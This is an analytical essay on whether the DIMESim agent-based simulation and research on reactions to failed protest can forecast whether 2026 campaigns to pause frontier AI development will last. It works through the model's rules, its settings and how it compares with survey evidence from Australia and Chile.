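# Whether research on sustained and transient protest predicts the course of movements against frontier AI

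## What counts as a sustained movement, and the argument to be tested

Pause campaigns are organised public efforts to stop the development of more capable artificial intelligence, temporarily or permanently. They grew sharply but unevenly in the autumn of 2026. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported about two dozen protesters on 17 September. A month later, activists rallied across 50 US cities and college campuses to demand a freeze, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). On 21 November PauseAI, a group that began in the Netherlands in 2023, led a march through London to Downing Street. Haberler's *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (2026) put the crowd in the hundreds, while Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put it at around 1,000. Hundreds marched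 in London again two weeks later. In San Francisco, however, KQED found about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in October, no more than had turned out in the city in September.

Most research on protest concerns why people join. A smaller part concerns why they stay, and it includes a general rule that one might apply to AI. Thomas, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation*, built a computer simulation, DIMESim, in which protesters repeatedly appeal to an authority, defined as whoever they ask for change and whose answer they read as success or failure. Simulated movements lasted when the authority was responsive, meaning that its answer often counted as a success, and when supporters could contest a failure by reading it as another kind of success. When the authority kept refusing and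 supporters could not reinterpret the refusal in this way, most of them stopped acting.

That simulation has one authority, and its builders mainly had governments in mind. Pause campaigners address governments too, but they also address frontier developers, the several competing companies that train the most capable general AI models. It is far from obvious that a rule about contests with a single authority also holds for contests with several competing companies.

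### Terms

Collective action is anything people do together, or on a group's behalf, to advance the group's goals, from signing a petition to blocking a road. Thomas and colleagues classify it by how authorities view it. Conventional actions, such as petitions, lobbying and peaceful demonstrations, are common and meet with approval. Radical actions are those that authorities regard as unusual and undesirable, from civil disobedience to sabotage. Radical action therefore need not be violent, and includes a peaceful sit-in at a company's gate as well as damage to its machines. The classification also depends on who governs, since a march that the police escort in one country may be a crime in another.

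Active supporters are taking part now, while latent supporters are inactive but have a settled preference for one kind of tactic if they return. Someone who marched once, then stayed at home, but would march again is a latent conventional supporter. Someone who is also inactive, but has decided that marching is useless and would next time chain herself to a gate, is a latent radical supporter. An observer could not tell the two apart while they are inactive. Thomas and colleagues use the term latent radicalism for the state in which most of a movement's supporters are latent radicals, and they think it may help to explain why mass protest sometimes erupts with so little warning.

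The contrast between sustained and transient movements goes back to the first version of their paper, from August 2024, in which they asked what turns protest into an "enduring, sustained movement" and what leaves it at "one-off protests". In a sustained movement, a substantial share of supporters keep acting over repeated rounds of protest and response. In a transient movement, most supporters stop after one or a few rounds, whatever they still believe. Nearly half of the simulated supporters were still acting at the end of the friendliest scenario, and at most about a fifth at the end of the harshest. Real movements will often fall between these, and nobody has set a threshold for "substantial", so it is a matter of judgement.

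### Four things that can last

People who say that a movement "lasted" may be referring to a person's participation, an organisation, a campaign for one demand, or the movement as a whole, and these have different lifespans.

A person's activism can outlast a campaign. Betty Gram joined the American campaign for women's suffrage in 1917, went to jail five times and went on hunger strike twice. After women won the vote in 1920, she remained active for women's rights and other causes for decades. More often, people drop out before the campaign ends. Chewinski and Corrigall-Brown (2022), in *Disengagement and Social Movements*, cite a survey in which 34 per cent of Americans had attended at least one protest event in the previous year, and ask what becomes of such people. Some stay involved, but much activism stops.

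Organisations can outlive their original purpose. Suffragists formed the National Woman's Party in 1916 to win the vote and won it four years later, but the party did not dissolve until 2021. Freeman (1975) complained that sociologists often mistook a movement's organisation for the movement itself and judged the movement's success by the organisation's, which usually misled them. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the organiser's page for the October walkout, lists the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March and National Nurses United among the partners. None of these groups was founded to work on AI, and any of them could drop the issue next year and continue its other work.

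A campaign for one demand can be much younger than the movement behind it. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) holds up the nuclear freeze as a model for AI campaigners. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student, published a four-page call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Local activists in Massachusetts put the idea on the ballot in three state Senate districts and won 59 per cent of the vote. Just over two years after the call appeared, an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York to support it. But the freeze campaign grew out of existing antinuclear and anti-war advocacy. Dating the movement from Forsberg's call would understate its age, and tracking only the word "freeze" could miss what its supporters did before and after.

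Whole movements can continue after they stop protesting in the streets. In 1976, members of the Women's Electoral Lobby in Australia were already complaining that the media thought the women's movement was over because its members no longer stood around with placards. According to *Understanding the Evolution of Social Movements*, from the ANU School of Politics & International Relations, the movement's influence on policy was then only beginning in many places. One researcher compared five movements in West Germany and found that the women's movement had the lowest proportion of protest events, even though there were many women's groups.

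DIMESim covers only part of this. It models individual protesters, the links between them and an authority, but not organisations with staff and bank accounts, or separate demands that supporters could drop or swap. It outputs the share of supporters who are acting and the tactics they lean towards. A forecast based on it is therefore about how many people keep turning out. PauseAI could keep its website, donors and slogan even if a forecast of decline came true.

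### Abeyance

Sociologists say a movement is in abeyance when it has lost its crowds but kept its core. Verta Taylor introduced the term into the study of movements in a 1989 article on American feminism between the winning of the vote and the 1960s. Her definition, quoted in *Meaning Work in the Movement that Cannot Move*, is "a holding process by which movements sustain themselves in nonreceptive political environments" and so provide continuity from one stage of mobilisation to another.

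Taylor studied the National Woman's Party, which had 60,000 members in the last years of the suffrage campaign, about 4,000 by 1945 and 1,400 by 1952, of whom it listed 200 as active. The climate was hostile. A popular book of 1947 described feminists as severe neurotics who were to blame for the country's problems, and by Taylor's account the party was the only group that still called itself "feminist". The leaders deliberately made the decline steeper because they preferred a small vanguard to a mass membership; one member called the party "an 'elect body' with a single point of agreement". Members quarrelled over this and over the autocratic manner of their leader, Alice Paul. Their commitment also left them quite isolated. According to ANU School of Politics & International Relations' summary of Taylor's explanation, close friendship based on shared values held them together.

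Members of the core helped to bring about the President's Commission on the Status of Women in 1961 and the inclusion of sex in the employment title of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Four of the ten people who signed the founding statement of the National Organization for Women, the main liberal group of the new feminist wave, came from the old party. Taylor and Crossley (2022) conclude in *Abeyance* that a movement in decline does not necessarily disappear, because pockets of activity may survive. *Social movements in abeyance in non-democracies* (2015) uses published documents and 17 interviews to trace the same pattern in much harsher conditions, in the women's movement under Franco's dictatorship in Spain.

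These cases show that a tiny core can carry a movement across decades. But they are weak evidence of how often that happens, because researchers look for movements that survived, and a core that disappeared leaves no one to interview. Abeyance can also harm a movement. The American scholars Sawyers and Meyer argued in a 1999 article, discussed by the ANU School of Politics & International Relations, that movements which withdrew from policy fights missed mobilisations they could have won. Time may also be short. Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, has spoken of possible extinction "in a short frame of time", and for a campaigner with that fear, twenty years of abeyance is hardly better than defeat.

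If 200 active members count as a living movement, hardly any movement ever ends, and a forecast of decline can't be usefully tested. Under the stricter definitions above, the National Woman's Party of 1952 was the remnant of a transient movement, because nearly everyone had stopped acting. The movement can still be described as in abeyance, meaning that a core survived. Latent support consists of people at home who would come back, and it can exist without a core, though then nobody is left to call them. A devoted core can also survive without latent support.

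### The argument in six premises

Somebody who wants to move from the simulation to a prediction about pause campaigns has to accept six things.

1. In the simulation, a movement goes quiet when the authority mostly signals failure and supporters cannot contest it. Modest changes to the model's settings that kept such a movement busy would break this premise.

2. Real supporters react to failure as simulated ones do, some giving up, some changing tactics and some growing more convinced of the cause. It would break if people who saw their campaign fail mostly carried on as before.

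3. Real movements can contest failure, and doing so keeps them going. This would be wrong if only the most committed supporters ever found a success in a defeat, and they would have stayed anyway.

4. Responsive authorities prolong movements. Evidence that concessions usually satisfy people and send them home would turn the premise upside down.

5. A set of competing companies can play the part of the authority. It breaks if one developer agrees, another refuses and a third ignores the protest, so that supporters have no common answer to react to.

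6. An observer can score the responses to AI campaigns as success or failure. If well-informed people looked at the same response and could not agree which it was, there would be nothing to feed into the rule.

Without the first two premises, the argument describes only how a computer program behaves and supports no rule about people. Premises 3 and 4 describe two ways of avoiding the quiet ending, and in the simulation either way alone does much to prevent it. If only premise 3 fails, campaigners cannot save the movement by describing a defeat more favourably, and the outcome depends entirely on what governments and companies concede. If premise 4 fails, the forecast becomes hard to interpret, because an absence of protest in 2028 might then mean that campaigners had got much of what they wanted.

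Premises 5 and 6 fit AI least well, and Thomas and colleagues more or less identify the weaknesses themselves. They list among their model's limits that a single actor represents the authorities and that this actor can signal only success or failure. They suggest that later versions might let authorities adjust their signals to what protesters do, and might add counter-protesters. The features the model leaves out are common in AI politics, where a company can answer a protest with a safety pledge and a faster release schedule in the same month.

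Even a response from governments alone can be hard to score. At the first AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that AI might cause catastrophic harm. Meindertsma regarded it as a small first step and kept asking for binding international treaties. The summit was a failure measured against PauseAI's demand for a halt to training the most powerful systems, but it looks like a success compared with the group's position that May, when it had only just held its first protest. The simulation would have to include which of these two views his supporters held.

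## The simulation behind the distinction

The first premise is about a computer program, so we can test it by examining how the program works. DIMESim is an agent-based model. It simulates a thousand supporters, or agents, who each follow set rules, to find out how they behave as a group. The agents' feelings follow the DIME model, a psychological account of four reactions to the outcome of a campaign. Supporters may draw away from the movement (disidentification), become more willing to change their tactics (innovation), come to see the cause as a matter of right and wrong (moralisation), or feel more motivated to work for it (energisation).

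More than two years after the first preprint, the study does not seem to have appeared in a journal. Thomas, Ye and colleagues list a rewritten version as under review on the model's code page, *DIMESim*. It has a third title, *Latent Radicalism Emerges from the Repeated and Incontrovertible Failure of Collective Action*, and adds the model's parts one at a time. The first experiment varies only how often the authority signals failure, the second lets supporters reinterpret a failure on their own, and the third lets them influence each other. The preprint still contains the fullest set of results.

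### One time step

At the start of each step, the authority sends all agents the same signal, which is "failure" with probability p and "success" otherwise. Because p is fixed for the whole run and each signal is drawn independently, the signal doesn't depend on earlier signals or on anything the protesters do. In a conference abstract also titled *DIMESim*, Thomas, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe success as the authority engaging with the movement and failure as the authority suppressing it, which leaves out the case where the authority ignores a protest.

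All agents accept a success. After a failure signal, each agent gets a chance to contest it, at first alone. The program draws a random number Z between 0 and 1, and the agent reads the failure as a success if

(1 − D/100) × Z > F

where D is the agent's disidentification, on a scale from 0 to 100, and F is a threshold that the modeller sets. The chance of re-framing is therefore 1 − F/(1 − D/100), or zero where that comes out negative. An agent that identifies fully with the movement has a chance of 1 − F, and the chance shrinks as the agent drifts away. With F at 0.8, an agent whose disidentification is 20 or more cannot re-frame at all.

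Agents that still see a failure then look at their neighbours in a network. If the share of neighbours who see a success is above a second threshold, φ, the agent also comes to see a success. This repeats for R rounds. Only favourable readings can spread, because neighbours can't change the view of an agent that already sees a success. Agents have twelve neighbours on average, though a few have far more, and many of an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other.

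Each agent now has a view of how the protest went, and its four states shift accordingly. Let B be 1 if the agent perceives a failure and −1 if it perceives a success, and let x be 1 if it leans towards conventional tactics and −1 if it leans towards radical ones. Then

new D = old D + βB + λx + γBx + ω

Here β is the effect of the outcome, λ the effect of the tactic, γ the effect of the two in combination, and ω a random number between 0 and 1. The program cuts off any result below 0 or above 100. Innovation (I), moralisation (M) and energisation (E) follow the same equation with their own coefficients. All the coefficients come from *Failure leads protest movements to support more radical tactics*, a meta-analysis of nine experiments on the effects of a one-off failure. DIMESim applies these coefficients thousands of times in a row.

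Finally the agent decides whether to act and how:

- It stays inactive if D > (I + M + E)/3, and otherwise acts.
- It changes tactics if I > (M + E)/2, and otherwise keeps to the tactic it last used.

The first rule compares estrangement with the average of the other three states. Under the second, an agent whose innovation stays high changes tactics every time it acts, going from a march to a blockade and back. Thomas and colleagues call such agents innovators. Conventional, radical and innovating agents can each be active or latent, which makes six types.

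### The friendly and the harsh scenario

Thomas and colleagues repeated each experiment 20 times, with 1,000 agents and 10,000 steps per run. Every agent started out active and conventional. The reported shares are averages over the last 500 steps, when the population had settled.

The friendly scenario sets p, F and φ to 0.2, so the authority signals failure only one time in five and supporters can easily contest a failure, alone or together. At the end, 48 per cent of agents are latent conventional, 31 per cent are active innovators and 14 per cent are active conventional. The harsh scenario sets all three values to 0.8. At the end, 79 per cent of agents are latent radical, 14 per cent are active conventional and the other four types make up the remaining 7 per cent.

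The share of agents who only march and petition is thus 14 per cent in both scenarios. The friendly scenario adds innovators, who use radical tactics about half the time. Radical action is therefore more common in the friendly scenario, where roughly 15 per cent of agents take it in any step, than in the harsh one, where at most 7 per cent could be doing so. When Thomas and colleagues describe the friendly outcome as a moderate, conventional movement and the harsh one as radicalised, they are counting the leanings of inactive agents as well as the actions of active ones.

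### How far the result depends on the settings

Comparing two scenarios at opposite extremes can't show which of the three settings causes the difference. Thomas and colleagues therefore ran the model across the full range of p and F and kept collective re-framing difficult (φ at 0.8, with ten rounds of discussion). Latent radicals made up more than 60 per cent of the population, and up to 87 per cent, where p and F were both about 0.55 or higher. When either value was low, the population stayed mixed, with no type reaching half of it. A responsive authority is therefore enough to prevent mass latent radicalism even if supporters are bad at contesting failure, and supporters who are good at contesting it can largely make up for an unresponsive authority.

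When Thomas and colleagues removed re-framing, a p of 0.2 still produced a movement made up mainly of active protesters, while a p of 0.8 left more than 80 per cent of protesters inactive. They also found that the change between these outcomes is often abrupt, and that re-framing prevents latent radicalism only "up to moderate levels of repression". With p at 0.85, latent radicalism is already high at an F of 0.45 if collective re-framing is difficult, but low if it is easy.

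How easily supporters persuade each other matters much more than how long they talk. At those values of p and F, extra rounds of discussion made little difference when φ was below about 0.15 or above about 0.65. In between, most of the benefit came in the first four rounds. This makes sense because an agent that is persuaded only if four fifths of its neighbours see a success will rarely have that many, even after many rounds, while an agent that needs only a fifth will usually have enough at once.

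The agents' starting states had little effect on the results. Thomas and colleagues also began runs with every agent latent, with every agent radical, and with a random mixture. The harsh scenario still ended in latent radicalism. In the friendly scenario, a radical start put innovators ahead of latent conventional agents, but the outcome was otherwise similar.

The first premise would fail if modest changes to the settings kept a failing movement active, but in these runs they did not. The tests have gaps, however. Thomas and colleagues described how their network differs from a purely random one but reported no results for a random network, and they kept the same averages whenever they drew the coefficients. The abrupt boundary also makes forecasting difficult. Near it, a small error in p or F changes the prediction from a mixed, partly active movement to an almost silent one, and F, unlike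 a head count, does not obviously correspond to anything an observer could measure.

### One supporter, worked by hand

Thomas and colleagues attribute the harsh outcome to repeated failure that supporters cannot contest. The published coefficients show how failure produces this outcome. The calculation here, which Thomas and colleagues do not report, uses the average coefficients from the table in the preprint and ignores their spread except where stated.

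An average supporter starts with disidentification at 25, innovation at about 17, moralisation at 58 and energisation at 67. It has a 73 per cent chance of re-framing a failure on its own if F is 0.2, and no chance if F is 0.8. Its states then change in each step by the following amounts, before noise.

| State | Conventional, sees failure | Conventional, sees success | Radical, sees failure | Radical, sees success |
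|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disidentification | −5.67 | −8.99 | +10.33 | +4.33 |
| Innovation | +2.00 | −1.34 | −2.00 | +1.34 |
| Moralisation | +1.33 | −1.99 | +1.33 | −0.67 |
| Energisation | +6.67 | −3.33 | −0.01 | −3.33 |

Surprisingly, the first row shows that a conventional protester who sees the campaign fail moves closer to the movement, though less than one who sees it succeed. This is because failure by itself adds 2.33 points to disidentification, while a conventional leaning subtracts 7.33. With average coefficients, failure alone therefore never makes a conventional protester leave, however long it goes on. A radical protester becomes more estranged after a failure and, more slowly, after a success, so supporters leave the simulated movement only after turning radical.

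In the harsh scenario, the supporter's disidentification falls to zero within about five steps. From then on the supporter re-frames one failure signal in five, and so perceives a failure in 64 per cent of steps. Energisation reaches its maximum of 100 in about ten steps. Innovation starts far below energisation and moralisation, but it gains about 1.3 points a step, including average noise, while moralisation gains about 0.6. After about 64 steps innovation exceeds the average of the other two, and by the second decision rule the supporter changes tactics.

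An unbroken run of failures would not make the average supporter switch, because all three states would end up at 100 and the rule requires innovation to be strictly higher than the average of the other two. A single success would then be enough, because it lowers innovation by 1.34 points and that average by 2.66. Supporters whose moralisation grows more slowly than usual can switch during a run of failures.

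Once the supporter has turned radical, the effects of failure reverse. Each failure now adds about ten points to disidentification and takes two off innovation, so the supporter sticks to radical tactics while losing its attachment to the movement. A success straight after the switch may send it back to marching. Otherwise, after about nine failures, disidentification passes the average of the other three states and the supporter stops acting, becoming a latent radical.

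The agent then stays inactive. Its states keep changing, and in the harsh scenario its disidentification rises to 100 and its innovation falls towards zero, so neither decision rule will make it active again. It can also no longer re-frame failures alone, because the chance of doing so falls to zero as disidentification rises. If its neighbours are in the same condition, none of them can persuade it. Re-framing can keep supporters from reaching this condition, but does little for those already in it.

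The same arithmetic roughly reproduces the map. Failures must make up more than about 55 per cent of signals for a latent radical's innovation to keep falling, which keeps it a latent radical. That threshold is very close to the value of p at which latent radicals take over in the published results. A conventional supporter's innovation starts to rise only if the supporter perceives failure in more than about a quarter of steps. For a fully identified supporter without persuasive neighbours, p times F must therefore be above a quarter. The product is 0.30 when both are 0.55, and 0.04 in the friendly scenario.

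In the friendly scenario, repeated success lowers all four states of an average conventional supporter until, after about forty steps, counting the average noise, they are all at zero. The supporter then has no disidentification with the movement, but also no energy or moral conviction. Under the printed rule, an agent stays inactive only if its disidentification is higher than the average of its other states, so this supporter should act. Yet Thomas and colleagues report that 48 per cent of agents are conventional and inactive. A rough estimate that allows for the spread of the coefficients puts about 43 per cent of agents permanently at zero on all four states, which is close enough to suggest that the two groups are largely the same agents. The most likely explanation is that the program makes agents inactive when there is a tie, although under the printed rule they should act. Someone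 could settle the matter by running the public code.

If that is right, the size of the sustained movement depends heavily on a tie-break. The opposite rule would leave about 93 per cent of agents active in the friendly scenario instead of 45. That would strengthen the contrast with the harsh scenario, so the first premise does not depend on the tie-break. But the 45 per cent figure should not serve as an estimate of how many supporters would keep protesting if a government or company were responsive.

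### Latent radicalism

Most models of protest treat people as either taking part or not. DIMESim also records what inactive people would do next, which led its builders to the idea of latent radicalism. They compare a movement in this state to dry tinder awaiting a spark, and cite Tahrir Square in Cairo in 2011 as an example of a sudden eruption.

The simulation produces latent radicals but includes no events that could suddenly mobilise them. Thomas and colleagues propose that a later version could add events such as a public injustice, which might renew people's identification with the movement and bring them all out at once. That is a reasonable guess, but none of the published runs tests it, and the average coefficients count against it. With those coefficients, a latent radical's disidentification rises after both failure and success, so the agent can return only once its leaning has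 switched back to conventional tactics. A long run of concessions could cause that switch, but the latent radicals would then mostly return to conventional protest.

People in this state also have a strange combination of traits, being both highly moralised and highly disidentified. They care intensely about the cause but no longer feel part of the movement for it, so a call from its leaders might not reach them. They might return to protest with another group or act alone, but the model includes neither rival groups nor lone actors.

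Someone who leans towards radical tactics is not necessarily ready to use them. *A primer on politicization, polarization, radicalization, and activation* separates the motivation to act from the preparedness to act, gives each its own threshold, and counts resources and know-how as part of preparedness. In DIMESim, an agent that leans towards blockades can mount one in the next step. But a real supporter who has given up on marching may not know how to organise a blockade and may have no friends who would join one. A population of latent radicals in the model's sense could therefore be much less likely to erupt into radical action than the tinder comparison suggests.

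Some survey data also conflict with the simulation on how alike such people would be. In the simulation, latent radicalism takes over most of the population whenever it appears, while successful movements contain a broad mixture of types. *How Collective-Action Failure Shapes Group Heterogeneity and Engagement* draws on surveys from before and after Australia's 2017 debate on marriage equality, which the supporters of change won. Success unified the 420 supporters in the sample, while the 419 opponents split into four groups, ranging from people resigned to the result to people with a renewed commitment to the cause. The two findings may be compatible, since the Australian opponents had lost once and the simulated agents had lost thousands of times. But a pause campaign with a handful of defeats is much closer to the Australian case, so one should expect its supporters to divide before they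 become alike.

A researcher could not confirm that a movement had reached this state from the absence of protest alone, since people also stay home when they have lost interest or are satisfied. The researcher would have to ask former protesters what they would do next, and their answers would still be about a hypothetical future.

### What the model leaves out

All 1,000 agents in DIMESim belong to the movement from the first step, and Thomas and colleagues name the mobilisation of newcomers as a task for later models. *A dynamic model of nonviolent resistance strategy* does include recruitment. Most of its agents are civilians who may stay inactive or join the resistance, and those who join alternate between protest and dormancy. Members of the security forces and the powerful elites on whom the regime depends can also change sides. In such a model, a movement can lose most of its early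 supporters and still grow if new ones arrive faster. No setting of DIMESim could produce a rise like that of the pause campaigns in the autumn of 2026. At best, it can describe what happens to a young movement's initial supporters.

The agents also risk nothing by protesting. They do not lose wages or friends, and the police never arrest them. Such risks are central to older models. Alessandro Moro's *Understanding the Dynamics of Violent Political Revolutions in an Agent-Based Framework* describes an influential one by Joshua Epstein, in which people rebel when their grievance, after allowing for the risk of arrest, exceeds a personal threshold. Epstein's simulated population was mostly calm, with outbursts of violence at irregular intervals. These resemble the sudden eruptions that Thomas and colleagues want to explain, and Epstein's model produced them without latent radicals. In *An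 Agent-Based Model of Centralized Institutions, Social Network Technology, and Revolution*, people also incur a penalty for acting differently from their friends or against their own preferences. Someone who would rather march peacefully may face a larger penalty for marching than for fighting if everyone else in the neighbourhood is fighting the police.

Failure may affect tactics differently if protesters vary in how much they will risk and sacrifice, as Hobbs and Onursal (2025) assume in *The Dynamics of Protest Radicalization*. In their formal models, having enough moderates makes the more radical participants less willing to escalate. DIMESim lacks this effect because its agents influence each other's view of whether a protest succeeded but not each other's choice of tactics. If Hobbs and Onursal are right, and if moderates are the first to give up after a defeat, those who remain may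 well escalate openly. A forecaster using DIMESim would expect very little visible radical action at that point, since active radicals never exceed 4 per cent of the population anywhere on the map of p and F. Hobbs and Onursal also have stronger evidence, since they tested their hypotheses on records of real protests from the Mass Mobilization Project and found support for them.

The simulated movement has no opponents either. *An Agent-Based Model of Online Protest and Repression in Authoritarian Settings* (2025) shows one way to include them. Its agents are protesters and repressors who meet on social media, and a simulation can end with either an enduring campaign or the silencing of dissent. In such a model, a movement may go quiet because repressors drove it off the platform, even though its members still believe it could win. DIMESim's agents go quiet only through changes in their own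 four states.

Perhaps the model's strangest omission is that protest has no effect on the authority. The authority's signals depend on p alone, so a thousand agents in the street are no more likely to obtain a success than ten. The model also contains no demand that the authority could grant once and for all, and a movement that receives 8,000 success signals carries on as if it had won nothing. Real authorities respond to pressure, and may also concede just enough to send people home. Thomas and colleagues envision a more adaptable authority in later versions, which might try to keep latent radicalism low. In the current version p is fixed, so a forecaster has to assume that the authority will grant protesters success about as often in the future as it has in the past.

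These problems are worrying because the model has no record of matching real movements. Its coefficients come from real people, whereas many models use numbers chosen for convenience. But Thomas and colleagues did not fit the model to the history of any movement, or check whether one that met with repeated refusal declined as the simulation predicts. They write in their conference abstract of "the ability for DIMESim to predict real-world emergent protest movements", but present only simulated runs there. By contrast, Moro cites a model by Dan Braha that reproduces the distribution of real episodes of unrest.

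Finally, the simulation doesn't specify how much real time a step represents. It could be a day of news or a year between international summits. By the hand calculation, an average supporter in the harsh scenario takes about 75 steps to turn radical and then drop out. If each step is a monthly protest, this takes more than six years, and PauseAI, which held its first protest in May 2023, would still be well short of that. If each step is a day on which supporters read the news and judge whether they are winning, it takes about eleven weeks.

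## How supporters react when a campaign fails

The second premise is that real supporters react to failure as the simulated ones do. Psychologists have found that after a failure people can give up, change tactics or grow more convinced of the cause. But they have mostly studied reactions to a single failure, often one that participants only imagined. The simulation also depends on how people react to a fortieth failure.

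### The four reactions

Louis, Thomas and colleagues, in *The Volatility of Collective Action*, describe protest as volatile, meaning that its intensity, targets and forms change swiftly and unexpectedly. The DIME model is their account of how a campaign's outcome contributes to this. After a success, people mostly repeat what they did last. After a failure, any of the model's four reactions may follow:

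- Disidentification shows in agreement with statements such as "I'm unhappy about being a member of this group".
- Innovation can lead from conventional tactics to radical ones or back again. Researchers have measured it with a task, in which people think of new ways to win over their local government.
- Moralisation might lead someone who used to think a gas field unwise to think it wrong.
- Energisation shows in agreement with statements such as "We need to redouble our efforts".

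In the model, people can give up, change course or try harder after a failure, so almost any individual reaction fits it. The model does rule out a uniform response, because failure should make supporters' reactions diverge more than success does. The simulation depends on stronger claims about how large each reaction is and whether it recurs with every new failure.

### Nine experiments on imagined protests

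The main evidence is *Failure leads protest movements to support more radical tactics*, the meta-analysis behind DIMESim's coefficients, which covers nine experiments with 1,663 participants in total. Participants included American and Australian opponents of gas mining, people on both sides of the Irish abortion debate, and Americans who wanted stricter or looser immigration rules (Dolan, 2022, *New research sheds light on the divergent responses of protesters*). Each participant read a randomly assigned scenario in which they had taken part in a protest that used either conventional or radical tactics and either succeeded or failed. The experiments averaged about 185 participants, or roughly 46 for each of the four combinations of tactics and outcome.

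Because the experiments assign participants to scenarios at random, differences in their answers can be attributed to the scenarios. In real movements, the effects of failure are harder to isolate because movements that fail also differ from those that succeed in many other ways, such as their opponents and their funding.

People who read that their protest had failed reported identifying less with the movement and feeling more energised than people who read that it had succeeded. They were also more willing to take radical action, agreeing more with statements such as "I intend to join protests chaining myself to farming equipment". Failure made people better at thinking of new strategies when the protest was conventional, but worse when it was radical.

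Winnifred Louis, who led the research, told Dolan that "the effect size for the failure effect is small" and that it varied significantly from one context to another. In some cases failure did not radicalise people at all. Her team could not consistently identify what explained the variation, but suspects that it depends on what supporters had expected, whom they blame and the norms around them.

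To build DIMESim, Thomas and colleagues converted the correlations from the experiments into points on a 100-point scale. The absolute numbers are therefore hard to interpret, but their relative sizes are informative. Averaged over the two tactics, failure adds 6.7 points to energisation, 4.7 to disidentification and 2.7 to moralisation, compared with success. The average effect on innovation is zero, because failure adds 3.3 points when the protest is conventional and subtracts 3.3 when it is radical. The largest effect comes from the tactic, since imagining a radical protest instead of a conventional one adds 14.7 points to disidentification, about three times as much as failure does.

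That large effect speeds up departures from the simulated movement. Without the extra estrangement from radical tactics, an average agent that has just turned radical would drop out after about 25 failures in a row instead of nine. Yet the participants in the experiments did not choose those tactics. They were told in the scenario that they had used them, and a person who would never chain herself to a tractor may well feel unhappy about belonging to a group in which she supposedly did. I see no reason to expect the same discomfort from a campaigner who chose to take up blockades after years of marching.

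The measure of innovation also fits the simulation only loosely. In the experiments, people scored highly on innovation if they thought of new ways to persuade a local government, and a better petition would presumably have counted. In DIMESim, a conventional agent with high innovation switches to radical action. The finding on radical intentions supports that switch more directly, but Louis called that finding small and variable.

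An average also cannot show whether the same people became both more estranged and more energised, or whether some quit while others worked harder. Louis favours the second reading, writing that some activists "pack up their bags and go home", others double down, and a third group changes tactics. In DIMESim, nearly every agent has both reactions at once because the coefficients vary little around their averages, so the agents differ from one another less than the people Louis describes do.

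Two experiments in Chile suggest that supporters' reactions to failure depend on how involved they are in the movement. For the first, Carvacho, González and colleagues (2023), in *When social movements fail or succeed*, recruited 368 students who identified with the Chilean student movement, about half of whom took part in its actions. The students read a fake report on the movement's public support and on state spending on education, the two measures by which students in earlier interviews had judged its progress. When the report described failure, students who took part became more willing to act in future, while those who only sympathised became less willing. In the second experiment, with 169 people and an invented environmental organisation, failure strengthened the belief of people with a history of radical protest that the group could achieve its goals. In the simulation, by contrast,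 failure makes radical agents leave.

### Who leaves after a real defeat

Australia's 2017 vote on marriage equality let researchers study reactions to a real defeat rather than a hypothetical one. The "yes" side won with 61.6 per cent, and the government made the change law by the end of the year. *How Collective-Action Failure Shapes Group Heterogeneity and Engagement* divides the losing side into four groups: resigned acceptors, who disengaged; moderates, who partly disengaged but remained invested; stay-the-course opponents, who renewed their commitment and kept their old strategies; and innovators, who renewed their commitment and adopted new strategies.

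How people reacted to defeat seems to have depended partly on what they already felt. Before the result, the groups differed in how strongly they identified with their side, how angry they were and how much they believed it could achieve its goals. According to Carvacho and colleagues' summary of the study, people who identified more strongly were more likely afterwards both to take conventional action and to justify radical methods.

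The Australian findings support the premise's claim that supporters diverge, but they don't fit well with latent radicalism. In DIMESim's harsh scenario, nearly all the agents who lean towards radical tactics are inactive. In Australia, the innovators were generally the most likely both to justify radical action and to take conventional action, while the resigned acceptors were the least inclined to do anything. People who think a blockade is justified may not join one, but after this defeat the supporters with radical sympathies tended to be the more active ones.

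*I Get Knocked Down but I Get Up Again* (Yip, Thomas and colleagues, 2025), which very probably used the same sample of 839 Australians, found that 453 of them had taken no action for their side in the six weeks before the first survey. Some of those who seemed to disengage may therefore have been doing little beforehand. The people who had taken action are a better comparison for DIMESim's agents, who all start out active.

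Yip and colleagues studied why some of those people persist. They proposed that persistence depends on autonomous motivation, which means acting because the cause is part of one's values and sense of self. A typical questionnaire item is "These actions are a fundamental part of who I am". The opposite is controlled motivation, such as acting out of guilt or to avoid criticism. They expected autonomous motivation to matter most after a defeat, when supporters have a reason to leave.

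In their first study, Yip and colleagues followed 186 people, 111 on the winning side and 75 on the losing side. Those with more autonomous motivation before the result identified more strongly with their side afterwards, and people who identified more strongly intended to do more. The researchers found no significant difference between winners and losers in how much motivation mattered, but with so few participants, they had only a 48 per cent chance of detecting a small difference.

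Their figures also bear on whether people mostly carry on as before, which would break the premise. What people intended to do before the vote was by far the best predictor of what they intended to do after it. With the other measures held equal, each additional point on a seven-point scale beforehand went with an additional 0.78 of a point afterwards. Supporters who were more willing to act than others before the vote largely remained so. That would also happen if everyone on the losing side had become a little less willing, so the figure does not show that defeat had no effect. It does suggest that devoted campaigners rarely give up after one defeat.

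Even this may be too optimistic, because 200 of the 386 people who had taken action before the vote did not answer the second survey. People who have given up on a cause are probably less likely to fill in another questionnaire about it.

### One lost campaign or a losing movement

In the second study, Yip and colleagues let Australians choose the cause in which they had been most active over the past year. Two to five weeks later, some participants described at least three ways their movement had failed, some described successes, and a control group wrote nothing. The final sample was 137 people. The writing task did not have its intended effect, because participants who wrote about failures rated their movement's failures no higher than the others did. All three groups scored their movement above the midpoint for both failure and success.

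So these supporters believed their movements were both failing and succeeding. A DIMESim agent has to see one or the other at each step. It is hard to say what an agent that saw both would do, and most supporters of long campaigns may see both.

The sample also shows that some people are only loosely attached to a cause. Of the 285 people with usable answers to both surveys, which were a few weeks apart, 103 named a different cause the second time as the one in which they had been most active over the past year. Some may have been active in several movements and found it hard to choose. But a person who moves from animal rights to climate change has stopped acting for the first cause without becoming estranged from it, and DIMESim can't represent this because its agents have no other cause to move to.

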